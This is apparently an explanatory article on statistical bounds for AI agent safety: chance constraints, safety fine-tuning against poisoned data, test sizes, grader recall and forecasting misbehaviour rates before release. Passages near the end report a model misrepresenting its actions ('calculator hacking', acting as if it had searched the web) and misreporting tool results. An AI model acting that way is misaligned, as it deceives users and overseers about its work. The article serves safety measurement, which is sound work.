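In a non-convex problem, several groups of scenarios may each be enough to produce the same solution, so Garatti and Campi define *k* as the size of the smallest such group. Finding that group can mean trying an enormous number of combinations, but the company can use any sufficient group it finds. The resulting bound is still valid because the bound only gets looser as *k* increases.

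Ordinary neural network training fails the second condition. If the company adds a session that the network already handles correctly, training on it still shifts the weights a little. Reproducing the final network exactly may then require almost every training example, and when *k* equals *N* the bound is 100%.

### Why billions of weights are too many

Even setting convexity aside, the 2008 theorem is useless for a large network because the network has too many variables. When *N* is smaller than *d*, the sum includes every possible number of heads, so it equals 1 and the theorem guarantees only that a probability is at most 1. With 100,000 logged sessions, this happens for any model with more than 100,000 adjustable weights.

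Language models have far more. For one with 8 billion weights and a tolerance of 1%, the sample would have to contain roughly 800 billion sessions, or 80,000 years of the company's traffic. This theorem therefore can't support any claim about new sessions based on a large network's performance on the data used to adjust it. That doesn't imply that the network breaks the rule often.

### Tuning on few scenarios and checking on many

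The number of variables matters because the same scenarios are used both to find the solution and to check it. Using separate scenarios for each step removes most of this problem. In *FAST*, Carè, Garatti and Campi solve the full optimisation problem on a small sample of *N*₁ scenarios, then adjust a single number using a larger sample of *N*₂ new ones.

For the support company, the single number can be the filter's threshold. The company first tunes the ten weights on a few sessions with the threshold at 5. It then keeps the weights fixed and lowers the threshold until the filter catches every leaking reply in the second sample. This always succeeds, because the filter blocks every reply once the threshold is below zero. The general version of FAST also needs a configuration that the designer knows in advance to be safe in every scenario, and it moves the tuned solution in a straight line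 towards that configuration.

The second step has only one variable, so it works like the time limit. If the final threshold has a violation rate above ε, all *N*₂ new sessions must have satisfied it by luck, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*N*₂. The company therefore needs

*N*₂ ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/β),

and *d* does not appear. For a tolerance of 1% and β at one in a million, *N*₂ is 1,382. Carè and colleagues suggest 20 scenarios per variable for the first step, which adds 200 for the ten weights. The total of 1,582 is less than half of the 3,260 that the original approach needs.

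Applied to the whole log, with 200 sessions for tuning and 99,800 for the threshold, this method supports a tolerance of about 1.4 in 10,000 instead of 3.3 in 10,000, without the company collecting more data. But if even one leaking reply in the second sample sets off no warning signs, the threshold has to fall below zero and the filter becomes useless. The company would then have to add a sign that detects such leaks and repeat the second step with unused sessions.

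Carè and colleagues compared the two approaches on a production plan for five machines and ten products with uncertain demand. They wanted a violation rate of at most 1%, with β at one in a billion. The original approach needed 10,580 scenarios and took 7,760 seconds. FAST used 1,000 scenarios for the plan and 2,062 for the adjustment, and took 95 seconds. Its guaranteed profit was about 1% lower, at 453.8 instead of 458.7.

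The first step can be much cruder than this. A small first sample may produce a poor solution and an adjustment that reduces performance, but it does not invalidate the bound from the second step. The company could train a network as its filter, by any method, and still get a valid bound by using new sessions to set only the threshold.

ROBIST, the method of Starreveld and colleagues, starts with one scenario, finds the best solution for it and checks that solution on the rest of the training data. If the solution fails too often, the method adds a scenario in which it failed. If the solution looks safer than necessary, the method removes a scenario. Occasionally, it does the opposite at random to avoid getting stuck. It then solves and checks again. Repeating this produces many candidate solutions, each based on a fairly small set of scenarios. The method uses a second dataset to help choose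 among them and a third, not used in the search, to provide the final guarantee.

If a share *p* of the *N* scenarios in the third dataset satisfies the constraint, the guaranteed share for the population is

max{*p* − √(*p*(1 − *p*)*r*), 0},

where *r* is 3.84/*N* at 95% confidence. The number of variables is again absent. However, Starreveld and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit of a very large test set, and the formula breaks down for a system with few failures. If all 1,000 test scenarios pass, *p* is 1, the square root is zero and the formula certifies that the system never fails. An exact calculation for 1,000 clean scenarios allows a violation rate of up to 0.3%. The company should use the exact calculation, because it hopes to find no violations in its own test.

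### Fine-tuning a language model under a chance constraint

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune language models on new tasks under the chance constraint that they propose in place of a constraint on the average. Each of their 5,000 safety examples pairs a prompt with a safe answer. The degradation Δ is how much lower the log-probability of that answer is under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples.

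In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less likely. The researchers replace the indicator with a ramp of steepness 10, so each example counts as

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0).

Requiring the average of this to be at most 0.05 means requiring the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. With these settings, the training therefore still controls an average, but a stricter one than usual, because improvements on some prompts can't offset deterioration on others. By Markov's inequality, this constraint also ensures that at most 5% of examples have Δ above 0.1.

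Let *G* be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is *G* ≤ 0, and let *L* be the loss on the new task. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇*L*, in which the loss falls fastest. Entesari and Fazlyab use the closest direction to it that keeps *G* under control:

−∇*L* − λ∇*G*, with λ = max{0, (κ*G* − ∇*G*·∇*L*)/‖∇*G*‖²}.

If the ordinary step is acceptable, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. If the model is exactly at the limit and the ordinary step would increase *G*, the correction removes the part of the step that increases it. The constant κ determines how quickly training has to restore the constraint after a violation. It is set to one divided by the step size, with the aim of restoring the constraint in a single step.

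The calculation is exact only if the values of *G* and its gradient are exact. In practice, the software estimates both from small batches of examples, so noise can push the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety buffer to guard against this. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first received safety training, which produced the aligned reference. It then learned one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers poisoned the task data by making half of the 1,000 training examples harmful requests with harmful answers. Each model then answered 700 new harmful prompts, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. The next table gives the share of harmful answers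 after training on film reviews, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original model | Aligned reference | No defence | Entesari and Fazlyab | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 79.4% |

For Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, the method prevented most of the increase in harmful answers caused by adding poisoned data. As the poisoned share of the data grew from 5% to 50%, the share of harmful answers rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the method and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence.

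The abstract makes the stronger claim that the method "consistently outperforms" existing ones, but the results do not support this. The method had the lowest share of harmful answers in four of the nine combinations of model and task. A competing defence, either SafeLoRA or AsFT, did better in the other five. Many of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the 34.0% for Qwen-3.5-4B has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is larger than the method's lead over the next-best defence.

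The researchers also report how harmful the worse answers were, using the 90th percentile of the classifier's score for the Qwen models and the median for Llama. They say the method is built to control these percentiles, but its value was not the lowest in any of the nine combinations.

The results better support a narrower claim, that the new method usually learns the task better than other methods that keep harm near the reference level. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that this is the fair comparison. SafeLoRA and AsFT are the main competitors by that standard, and the new method was more accurate than both in eight of the nine combinations. On the mathematics task with Qwen-3.5-4B, it solved 26.7% of the problems, while SafeLoRA and AsFT each solved less than 14%. However, its accuracy varied by 11 points between runs, and training without a defence reached 63.3%.

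The table also shows that the aligned reference, which the constraint takes as its standard, gives harmful answers to between 35.0% and 78.6% of the prompts. No improvement in the method could fix this problem. For two of the models, the reference is more harmful than the original model was before safety training. Fine-tuned Llama gave harmful answers to 77.6% of the prompts, which counts as a success because the reference did so for 78.6%.

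The 5% tolerance limits how often a prewritten safe answer becomes noticeably less likely on the 5,000 training prompts, not how often the model gives harmful answers. The model could still write a different, harmful answer, and results may differ on other prompts. A constraint could instead score the model's own answers, which Entesari and Fazlyab leave to future work. Even that would need a check on new prompts before it could support a claim about the population, because the model has far too many weights for the scenario theorem.

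### Applying the constraint to each reply

Kim and colleagues apply the constraint to each action the system takes rather than to the AI model's weights. The model's output feeds into an optimisation problem, whose solution is the best action with a probability of violating the constraint below a threshold. A second model, the safety classifier, estimates whether an action is safe.

Because the classifier makes mistakes, the method uses a separate set of labelled examples to measure how reliable it is. Suppose the support agent writes three drafts of each reply, and the classifier labels each draft as harmless or harmful. If 1 in 5,000 of the example replies that the classifier labels harmless actually leaks data, the system may send a draft labelled harmless only if the company accepts a risk of at least 1 in 5,000. If it accepts less, the agent has to hand the session to a person.

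The labelled examples may come from the training data, which would normally make the risk estimate too optimistic. Kim and colleagues correct for this by deliberately overestimating the risk, using a limit on how quickly a network's output can change. They tested the method on production planning, simulated robots and a chatbot, and report that at the strictest thresholds it was up to several orders of magnitude safer than existing methods.

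The probability still depends only on the classifier's output. If the classifier labels a namesake's address harmless as readily as the customer's own, both replies get the same estimated risk of 1 in 5,000, even if most leaks occur in sessions with customers who have namesakes. To set a stricter limit for those customers, the company would have to give the classifier data on which customers have namesakes and collect enough labelled replies from their sessions.

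## Testing a finished system against a log

After choosing a configuration by any method, the company can run the finished agent and count violations. Suppose for now that the 100,000 logged sessions come from the new agent, perhaps from a pilot, and are a fair sample of next year's traffic. Even then, careless counting can produce a bound 20 times too low.

### The exact bound

If the violation rate is *v* and the sessions are independent, a log of *n* sessions contains at most *k* violations with probability

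Σ C(*n*, *i*) *v*^*i* (1 − *v*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

This probability falls as *v* rises. The company counts *k* violations and sets its upper bound to the value of *v* at which this probability equals β. The bound is wrong only if the log contains unusually few violations, which has probability at most β.

With no violations, only the first term remains, so (1 − *v*)^*n* = β and

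*v* = 1 − β^(1/*n*) ≈ ln(1/β)/*n*.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is 2.996. This gives the "rule of three": after *n* clean sessions, the violation rate is at most about 3/*n*.

| Violations in 100,000 sessions | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Violations this allows in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.0047% | 474 |
| 5 | 0.0105% | 1,051 |
| 10 | 0.0170% | 1,696 |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying agents that work in several steps, traces these bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a two-sided version, which splits β between an upper and a lower bound. The two-sided version's upper bound for a clean log of this size would be 0.0037%. In one of that paper's examples, a model produced no harmful responses to a prompt at one temperature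 (the setting that controls how random the output is) and four at a higher temperature. Temperature is part of the configuration *x*, so the company needs a new test if it changes that setting.

Public safety tests are much smaller than the company's log. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds harfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts. Such a model would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT and a 59% chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the review has 2,100. A perfect result on AdvBench still supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses, at 95% confidence.

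### Planning the size of the test

As in the second step of FAST, the company needs about ln(1/β)/ε sessions without a violation to show that the agent meets a tolerance of ε. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 sessions at 95% confidence and 69,000 at 99.9%. But a test that allows no violations often rejects a good agent. The next table shows how an agent with a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, would do at 95% confidence.

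| Violations allowed | Sessions needed | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before the test. If it chooses after seeing how many violations turn up, the confidence is no longer 95%.

Testing many constraints also lowers the confidence that every bound holds. If the company computes a separate 95% bound for each of twenty rules, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing β by the number of rules. Because ln(20/0.05) is 5.99, the company needs 60,000 clean sessions for each rule instead of 30,000, but it can run all twenty checks on the same sessions. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

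Deciding in advance to count sessions that break any of the twenty rules avoids the correction. If there are none in 100,000, the rate of such sessions is at most 0.003%, and the rate for each rule can't be higher. But one wrong delivery date then counts as much as a disclosure.

Testing each safeguard separately can also help establish the bound. Suppose a record leaks only if the database permissions and the filter both fail, and let *v* be the probability of that. Each safeguard then fails with probability at least *v*, so *n*₁ tests of one and *n*₂ tests of the other all pass with probability at most (1 − *v*)^(*n*₁+*n*₂). The upper bound on *v* is therefore ln(1/β)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), even if the two safeguards tend to fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* attributes a general form of this bound to work from 2020. If 2 million automated tests of the permissions and 140,000 of the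 filter all passed, the company could reach its limit of 1.4 in a million. The tests would have to be independent and resemble the situations the safeguards face in real sessions.

### Sessions that are not independent

Suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 5,000 customers with 20 sessions each. If the agent fails only for customers who have a namesake, a customer's other 19 sessions add almost no information to the first. The company should then count customers. If none of the 5,000 had a violation, the share of customers who would is at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 20 times weaker than the bound of 0.003%. Since every customer has 20 sessions, the violation rate per session can't be higher than the share of affected customers. The company can therefore claim a rate of at most 0.06%, which allows 6,000 violations a year.

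The correct figure usually lies between these two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes an adjusted standard error that covers the range from fully independent items to groups that each count as one observation. In a common approximation, *n* sessions with *m* per customer are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent sessions, where ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same customer. If ρ is 0.1, the 100,000 sessions are equivalent to about 34,500 independent ones, and the bound is 0.0087%.

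The company can't estimate ρ from a clean log, however, because every session has the same outcome. It can instead look at the filter's totals, which vary even in harmless sessions. If high totals come mostly from the same customers or the same days, violations probably will too. Standard software may not handle grouped data with rare failures well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on grouped test questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every sample size.

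The groups can be much larger than one customer's sessions. If disclosures come from faulty software updates and the log spans 12 updates, it contains only 12 relevant observations. Even if all 12 updates were harmless, up to 22% of future ones could be faulty. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for treating interactions with a language model as a dependent process from the start, because contexts evolve, users respond to what they read, and developers update the model.

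The unit isn't always clear in published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the binomial formula.

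### Violations that the grader misses

The grader, the person or model that counts violations, may miss some. If its recall, the share of real violations it finds, is 80%, the detected rate is 0.8 times the true rate, so the company has to divide its bound by 0.8. For independent sessions, the bound rises from 0.003% to 0.00375%. If the company counts affected customers instead and the grader finds 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.06% to 0.075%.

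The company first has to find out what the recall is. Reviewing random sessions by hand would take too long, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 500,000 reviews to collect 50 violations. There are three quicker ways, each with a weakness:

- The company can insert other customers' data into harmless replies and see how many of these the grader flags. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.
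- It can collect real violations from another source, such as complaints or a second grader, and check how many the first grader found. If both miss the same kinds of violation, the result will be too high.
- It can review mainly suspicious sessions, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the selection. A violation that looks harmless has a large weight, so finding even one changes the estimate a lot.

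The estimate of recall has its own sampling error. If the grader finds 40 of 50 planted violations, its recall could be as low as 66%. When the company splits its 5% chance of error equally between the recall and the violation rate, the bound for customers rises from 0.075% to 0.11%.

Recall also depends on the kind of violation. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, checked a language-model judge on 855 labelled cases. The judge found 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality, but only 55 of 64 breaches of authorization and 12 of 16 inappropriate responses. So the company can't apply a recall measured on offensive language to its disclosure rule.

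The same judge wrongly reported a confidentiality breach in 95 of the 793 cases that had none. At that rate, the company would get about 12,000 false alarms in its log. There is a standard correction. If the grader flags a share *q* of sessions, has recall *r*, and correctly passes a share *c* of harmless sessions, then

*V* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*r* + *c* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates *r* and *c* from responses that people and the judge have both labelled. The correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Suppose the judge flags 0.11% of sessions and has a recall of 80%. The corrected violation rate is 0.0125% if the judge correctly passes 99.9% of harmless sessions, but six times higher, 0.075%, if it passes 99.95%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised scope, uses its corrected figures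 only as a check on the main result.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the tolerance instead. If the judge catches 80% of violations and flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, a tolerance of 0.01% for violations becomes a tolerance of 0.108% for flags. A flawless agent would still have 0.1% of its sessions flagged, so the company has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.108%. Even if it knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would need about 460,000 sessions to give a flawless agent a 50% chance of passing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the noise by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, but this introduces a small bias.

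When violations are rare, it is simpler to have a person check every flagged session. In the last example, that takes 110 reviews and leaves only missed violations as a problem, provided the reviewers are accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the measured recall shows how often the grader agrees with those labels, not how often it is right. The clearest sign of a poor grader is a confirmed complaint about a session it passed.

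### Tuning and testing on the same log

Suppose the company tries 1,000 filter settings on a log of 30,000 sessions, and each setting has a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000. Each setting has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so on average about 50 will show none, and the company will choose one of those. The company will see the error only when the chosen setting does worse on new sessions than it did on the log.

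The simplest remedy, as in FAST, is to keep part of the log out of the tuning. If the company reserves 70,000 sessions for a single final test and finds no violations, its bound is 0.0043%. It should put all of a customer's sessions in the same part, so that it doesn't test the filter on customers it used for tuning. If the agent fails, the company needs new sessions to test the repaired agent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that first selects a candidate model and then, in a separate test, uses Student's t-test to calculate an upper bound on its safety constraint. The t-test assumes that the average over the test data is normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for rare violations. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, about 90% of samples of 1,000 prompts contain no failure, and for those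 samples the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose among many settings and test them on the same data. For each setting, the company calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing so few violations if the true rate were exactly the tolerance, ε. A small p-value is evidence that the setting meets the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the pilot used a threshold of 6, and the log contains every draft with its total. The company can then work out which drafts stricter thresholds would have blocked.

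| Filter threshold | Harmless replies blocked | Violations in 100,000 sessions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.0103 |
| 5 | 1% | 4 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.22 |

With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only thresholds 2 and 3 pass. With fixed-sequence testing, thresholds 2 to 5 pass. The company tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, compares each p-value with the full 0.05, and stops at the first that fails. The probability of a false approval is still at most 5%, because a false approval requires the first inadequate threshold in the sequence to pass. The company must choose the order without looking at the test data.

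With 95% confidence, every threshold that passes meets the tolerance. The company can therefore use the same log to choose the passing threshold that blocks the fewest harmless replies, which is 5. The method doesn't require stricter thresholds to have fewer violations, and it can handle several settings and constraints at once. If no setting passes, the company has no setting to release.

**Conformal risk control.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a simpler rule. For a count of violations, it selects the loosest setting for which

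(violations + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100,000 sessions and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the rule allows up to nine violations, so it selects threshold 6. The proof uses the same symmetry between logged and new sessions as the argument for support scenarios.

The rule is more permissive because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the data used to choose the threshold and the new case. The company's violation rate is therefore at most ε on average over all the logs it might have drawn, but it may be higher for the log it has. For threshold 6, which had seven violations, the exact 95% bound is 0.013%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on marking tumours in images, with a limit of 10% on the average share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% with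 a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits were probably above the limit.

Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss in any session. The support company's filter may violate this condition, because a stricter filter sends more sessions to staff, who sometimes disclose data themselves. Without the condition, the average loss can be close to the maximum possible loss. The usual fix replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this can inflate the loss in individual cases, and that a milder fix gives a guarantee only as the sample size approaches infinity.

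### Stopping when the result looks good

A company might test 30,000 sessions, find a violation, and start again with 30,000 new ones until a batch has no violations. An agent with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each batch, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of the first ten.

The company can use a test that remains valid no matter when the company stops it. It chooses a rate *q* below ε and keeps a score, called an e-process, that starts at 1. After each clean session it multiplies the score by (1 − *q*)/(1 − ε), and after each violation by *q*/ε. If the true violation rate is ε or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The company can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below ε.

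With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *q* at a tenth of that, the score reaches 20 after about 33,300 clean sessions. A test of fixed size needs about 30,000. Each violation divides the score by ten, so the company needs about 25,600 more clean sessions to make up for it.

Several recent methods for language models build on this idea:

- *CELEUS* (2026) chooses which responses to label, favouring those it expects to be most informative. The model has to stay fixed before the evaluation data are drawn.
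- *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) runs one e-process for each possible threshold, divides the permitted error among them and uses the highest threshold that passes.
- *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that has to estimate its multipliers from a calibration sample. Its guarantee then holds only with high probability over that sample.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies a chance constraint to a single request. The system generates responses repeatedly, and an automatic verifier marks the invalid ones. After *n* responses, it calculates a radius

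√(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ)/(2*n*)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. If the share of invalid responses plus the radius is at most ε, the system returns the next response it generates. If the share minus the radius is above ε, or if the system reaches its limit on responses, it returns nothing. The constraint thus limits *p*(*s*), the probability of failure in one session, and not just its average.

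Mohandas tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a tolerance of 40%, at most 40 responses per question and δ = 0.05. The system approved all the easy questions after 9.3 responses on average and rejected all the hard ones after 6.1. Both averages are too low for the printed formula, which requires at least 17 responses for approval and at least 7 for rejection. The proof also does not establish that the bound holds for every *n* at once, because the error probabilities it uses for each *n* add up to more than δ.

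The method would be impractical at the support company's tolerances. Its radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the low variance of rare events. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the agent would need to generate about 350 million valid responses to one customer's message before sending a reply. The e-process above would need 33,300, which is still far too many for a live conversation.

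### Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed

The tests so far require the company to know what to count. In their study for OpenAI, Williams and colleagues also made a claim about kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They claimed that no such kind occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more in about 700,000 conversations that GPT-5.4, the system being judged, had with users in March 2026. They preregistered this claim, meaning that they recorded it and the test before looking at the results.

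They assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, and allowed a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough. Dividing 5% by 10 leaves 0.5% for each kind. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which a kind would appear fewer than 10 times with probability 0.5%:

Σ C(700,000, *i*) θ^*i* (1 − θ)^(700,000−*i*) = 0.005, summed from *i* = 0 to 9.

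The solution is the rate at which the kind would appear 20 times on average, which is 20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kinds.

The calculation is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption of perfect recall. Williams and colleagues have one positive example, a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Their audit would have found this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also note that detecting deception often depends on the model's intentions being visible in its written reasoning.

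If the audit detected each occurrence independently with probability 80%, the threshold would rise only to 0.0036%. Failing to recognise a whole kind is more worrying, because the audit will then miss every occurrence, however many conversations it covers. If there are ten kinds that appear at least 10 times, and the audit recognises each independently with probability 90%, it will miss at least one with probability 65%, far above the 5% in the calculation.

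The threshold also applies to each kind separately. Ten unknown kinds at 0.002% each would all be below it, but together they could affect 0.02% of conversations, or 2,000 of the support company's sessions a year.

The company can test its audit by planting invented kinds of misbehaviour, ten examples of each, without telling the auditors what to look for. If it plants ten kinds and the auditors find them all, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the audit recognises at least 74% of kinds like these. To claim at least 95% with the same confidence, it would have to plant 59 kinds, and the auditors would have to find every one.

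## Replaying old sessions with a new system

A binomial bound applies only to the agent whose sessions the company counted. The support company's log comes from the old agent, which asked customers for an order number, while the new agent often searches by name. To forecast the new agent's violation rate, the company has to estimate what would have happened if the new agent had served the same customers. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

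The available methods differ in how much of the log they keep:

| Method | Agent's replies | Customer's messages | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the logged sessions | Old agent's | Real | Real |
| Regenerate one reply | New agent's | Real up to that reply | Re-created for that reply |
| Simulate the whole session | New agent's | Simulated after the first | Simulated throughout |

### Reweighting logged outcomes

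Importance sampling keeps the logged sessions but changes how much each one counts. Let π₀ be the probability that the old agent would take the actions recorded in a session, and π₁ the probability that the new agent would. The session gets the weight *w* = π₁/π₀. With *y* = 1 for a session with a disclosure and 0 for any other, the estimated violation rate is

(*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ)/*n*.

A course of action appears in the log with frequency π₀, so multiplying by π₁/π₀ gives the frequency it would have under the new agent.

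Suppose the old agent searched by name in a random 1% of sessions, and the new agent will do so in 60%.

| First step | Logged sessions | Disclosures | Weight | Weighted disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by name | 1,000 | 5 | 0.60/0.01 = 60 | 300 |
| Ask for an order number | 99,000 | 1 | 0.40/0.99 ≈ 0.4 | 0.4 |

The old agent's violation rate was 0.006%, but the estimate for the new agent is 0.3%, fifty times as high. Almost all of that estimate comes from five sessions with a disclosure after a name search, and a sixth such session would have raised it to 0.36%. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², a common measure of how much information remains, is about 2,800 sessions instead of 100,000.

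The method also needs overlap, meaning the old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old agent had never searched by name, π₀ would be zero for those actions and the log would contain no such sessions to reweight. With one disclosure in 100,000 order-number sessions, the formula would still give an estimate of 0.0004%, but this would leave out the 60% of sessions in which the new agent searches by name.

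Even with overlap, the weights vary too much to be useful in sessions with many choices, because a session's weight is the product of the ratios for all its choices. Suppose that at each step the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new agent chooses the first one 80% of the time. Each ratio is either 1.6 or 0.4. The average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is 1.36, so after *T* steps the effective sample size is roughly 100,000/1.36^*T*.

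| Steps in a session | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 73,500 |
| 10 | 110 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 213 |
| 30 | 1.3 million | 10 |

A language model makes a choice at every token, which is a word or part of a word. Even if the two agents differ only slightly, with an average squared ratio of 1.05 per token, one 200-token reply reduces the log to about six effective sessions. The company can cap the weights, but the estimated violation rate will then be too low on average, because the cap lowers the weights of the sessions in which the agents differ most. The company also has to know how probable each logged reply was under the old agent, which it may not have recorded.

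Reweighting therefore works best for a few recorded choices, such as which tool the agent calls first. Its advantage is that the customers' reactions and the tool results are all real. A company that expects to use reweighting can have the current agent make a small share of those choices at random, provided the unusual choices are safe.

### Regenerating a reply or a whole session

For free text, the company can cut off an old conversation after one of the customer's messages and have the new agent write the next reply. The results don't need reweighting, because the reply comes from the agent being tested. The company can also generate that reply several times, which helps it tell whether every session has a small risk of failure or a few sessions are certain to fail.

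A customer's opening message doesn't depend on the agent, so replaying it is a nearly fair test of the new agent's first reply. Later messages respond to the old agent. By the third reply, the logged customer has usually typed an order number, so the new agent no longer needs the name search that makes it risky. Replay can't find a disclosure that requires two consecutive replies from the new agent.

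Simulating the whole session solves that problem by having another language model play the customer from the second message onwards. The company then has to show that the simulated customers react as real ones would. Williams and colleagues, whose method regenerates one reply, report that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. OpenAI still lists simulating several replies as a possible improvement.

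Regenerating single replies gives a violation rate per reply rather than per session. If a session contains five replies, the rate per session can be up to five times higher.

### How OpenAI forecasts a release

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of users' messages to a deployed model Y and have the unreleased model X write a new reply to each in an environment that resembles the live service. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour, *r*(X → Y), is the forecast for X.

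After the release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in live conversations with X, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the observed rate. If the grader misses a kind of violation both before and after the release, this comparison can't reveal the error, and the forecast will look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, OpenAI's employees, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. Excluding the API matters for the support company because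 an agent like its own would typically use it.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hateful text or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine concern the model's conduct, such as misreporting what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers finalized those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

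### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, but differences in those rates between models could still show the direction of change. The comparison covers nine categories of harmful content in each of three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the realised rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

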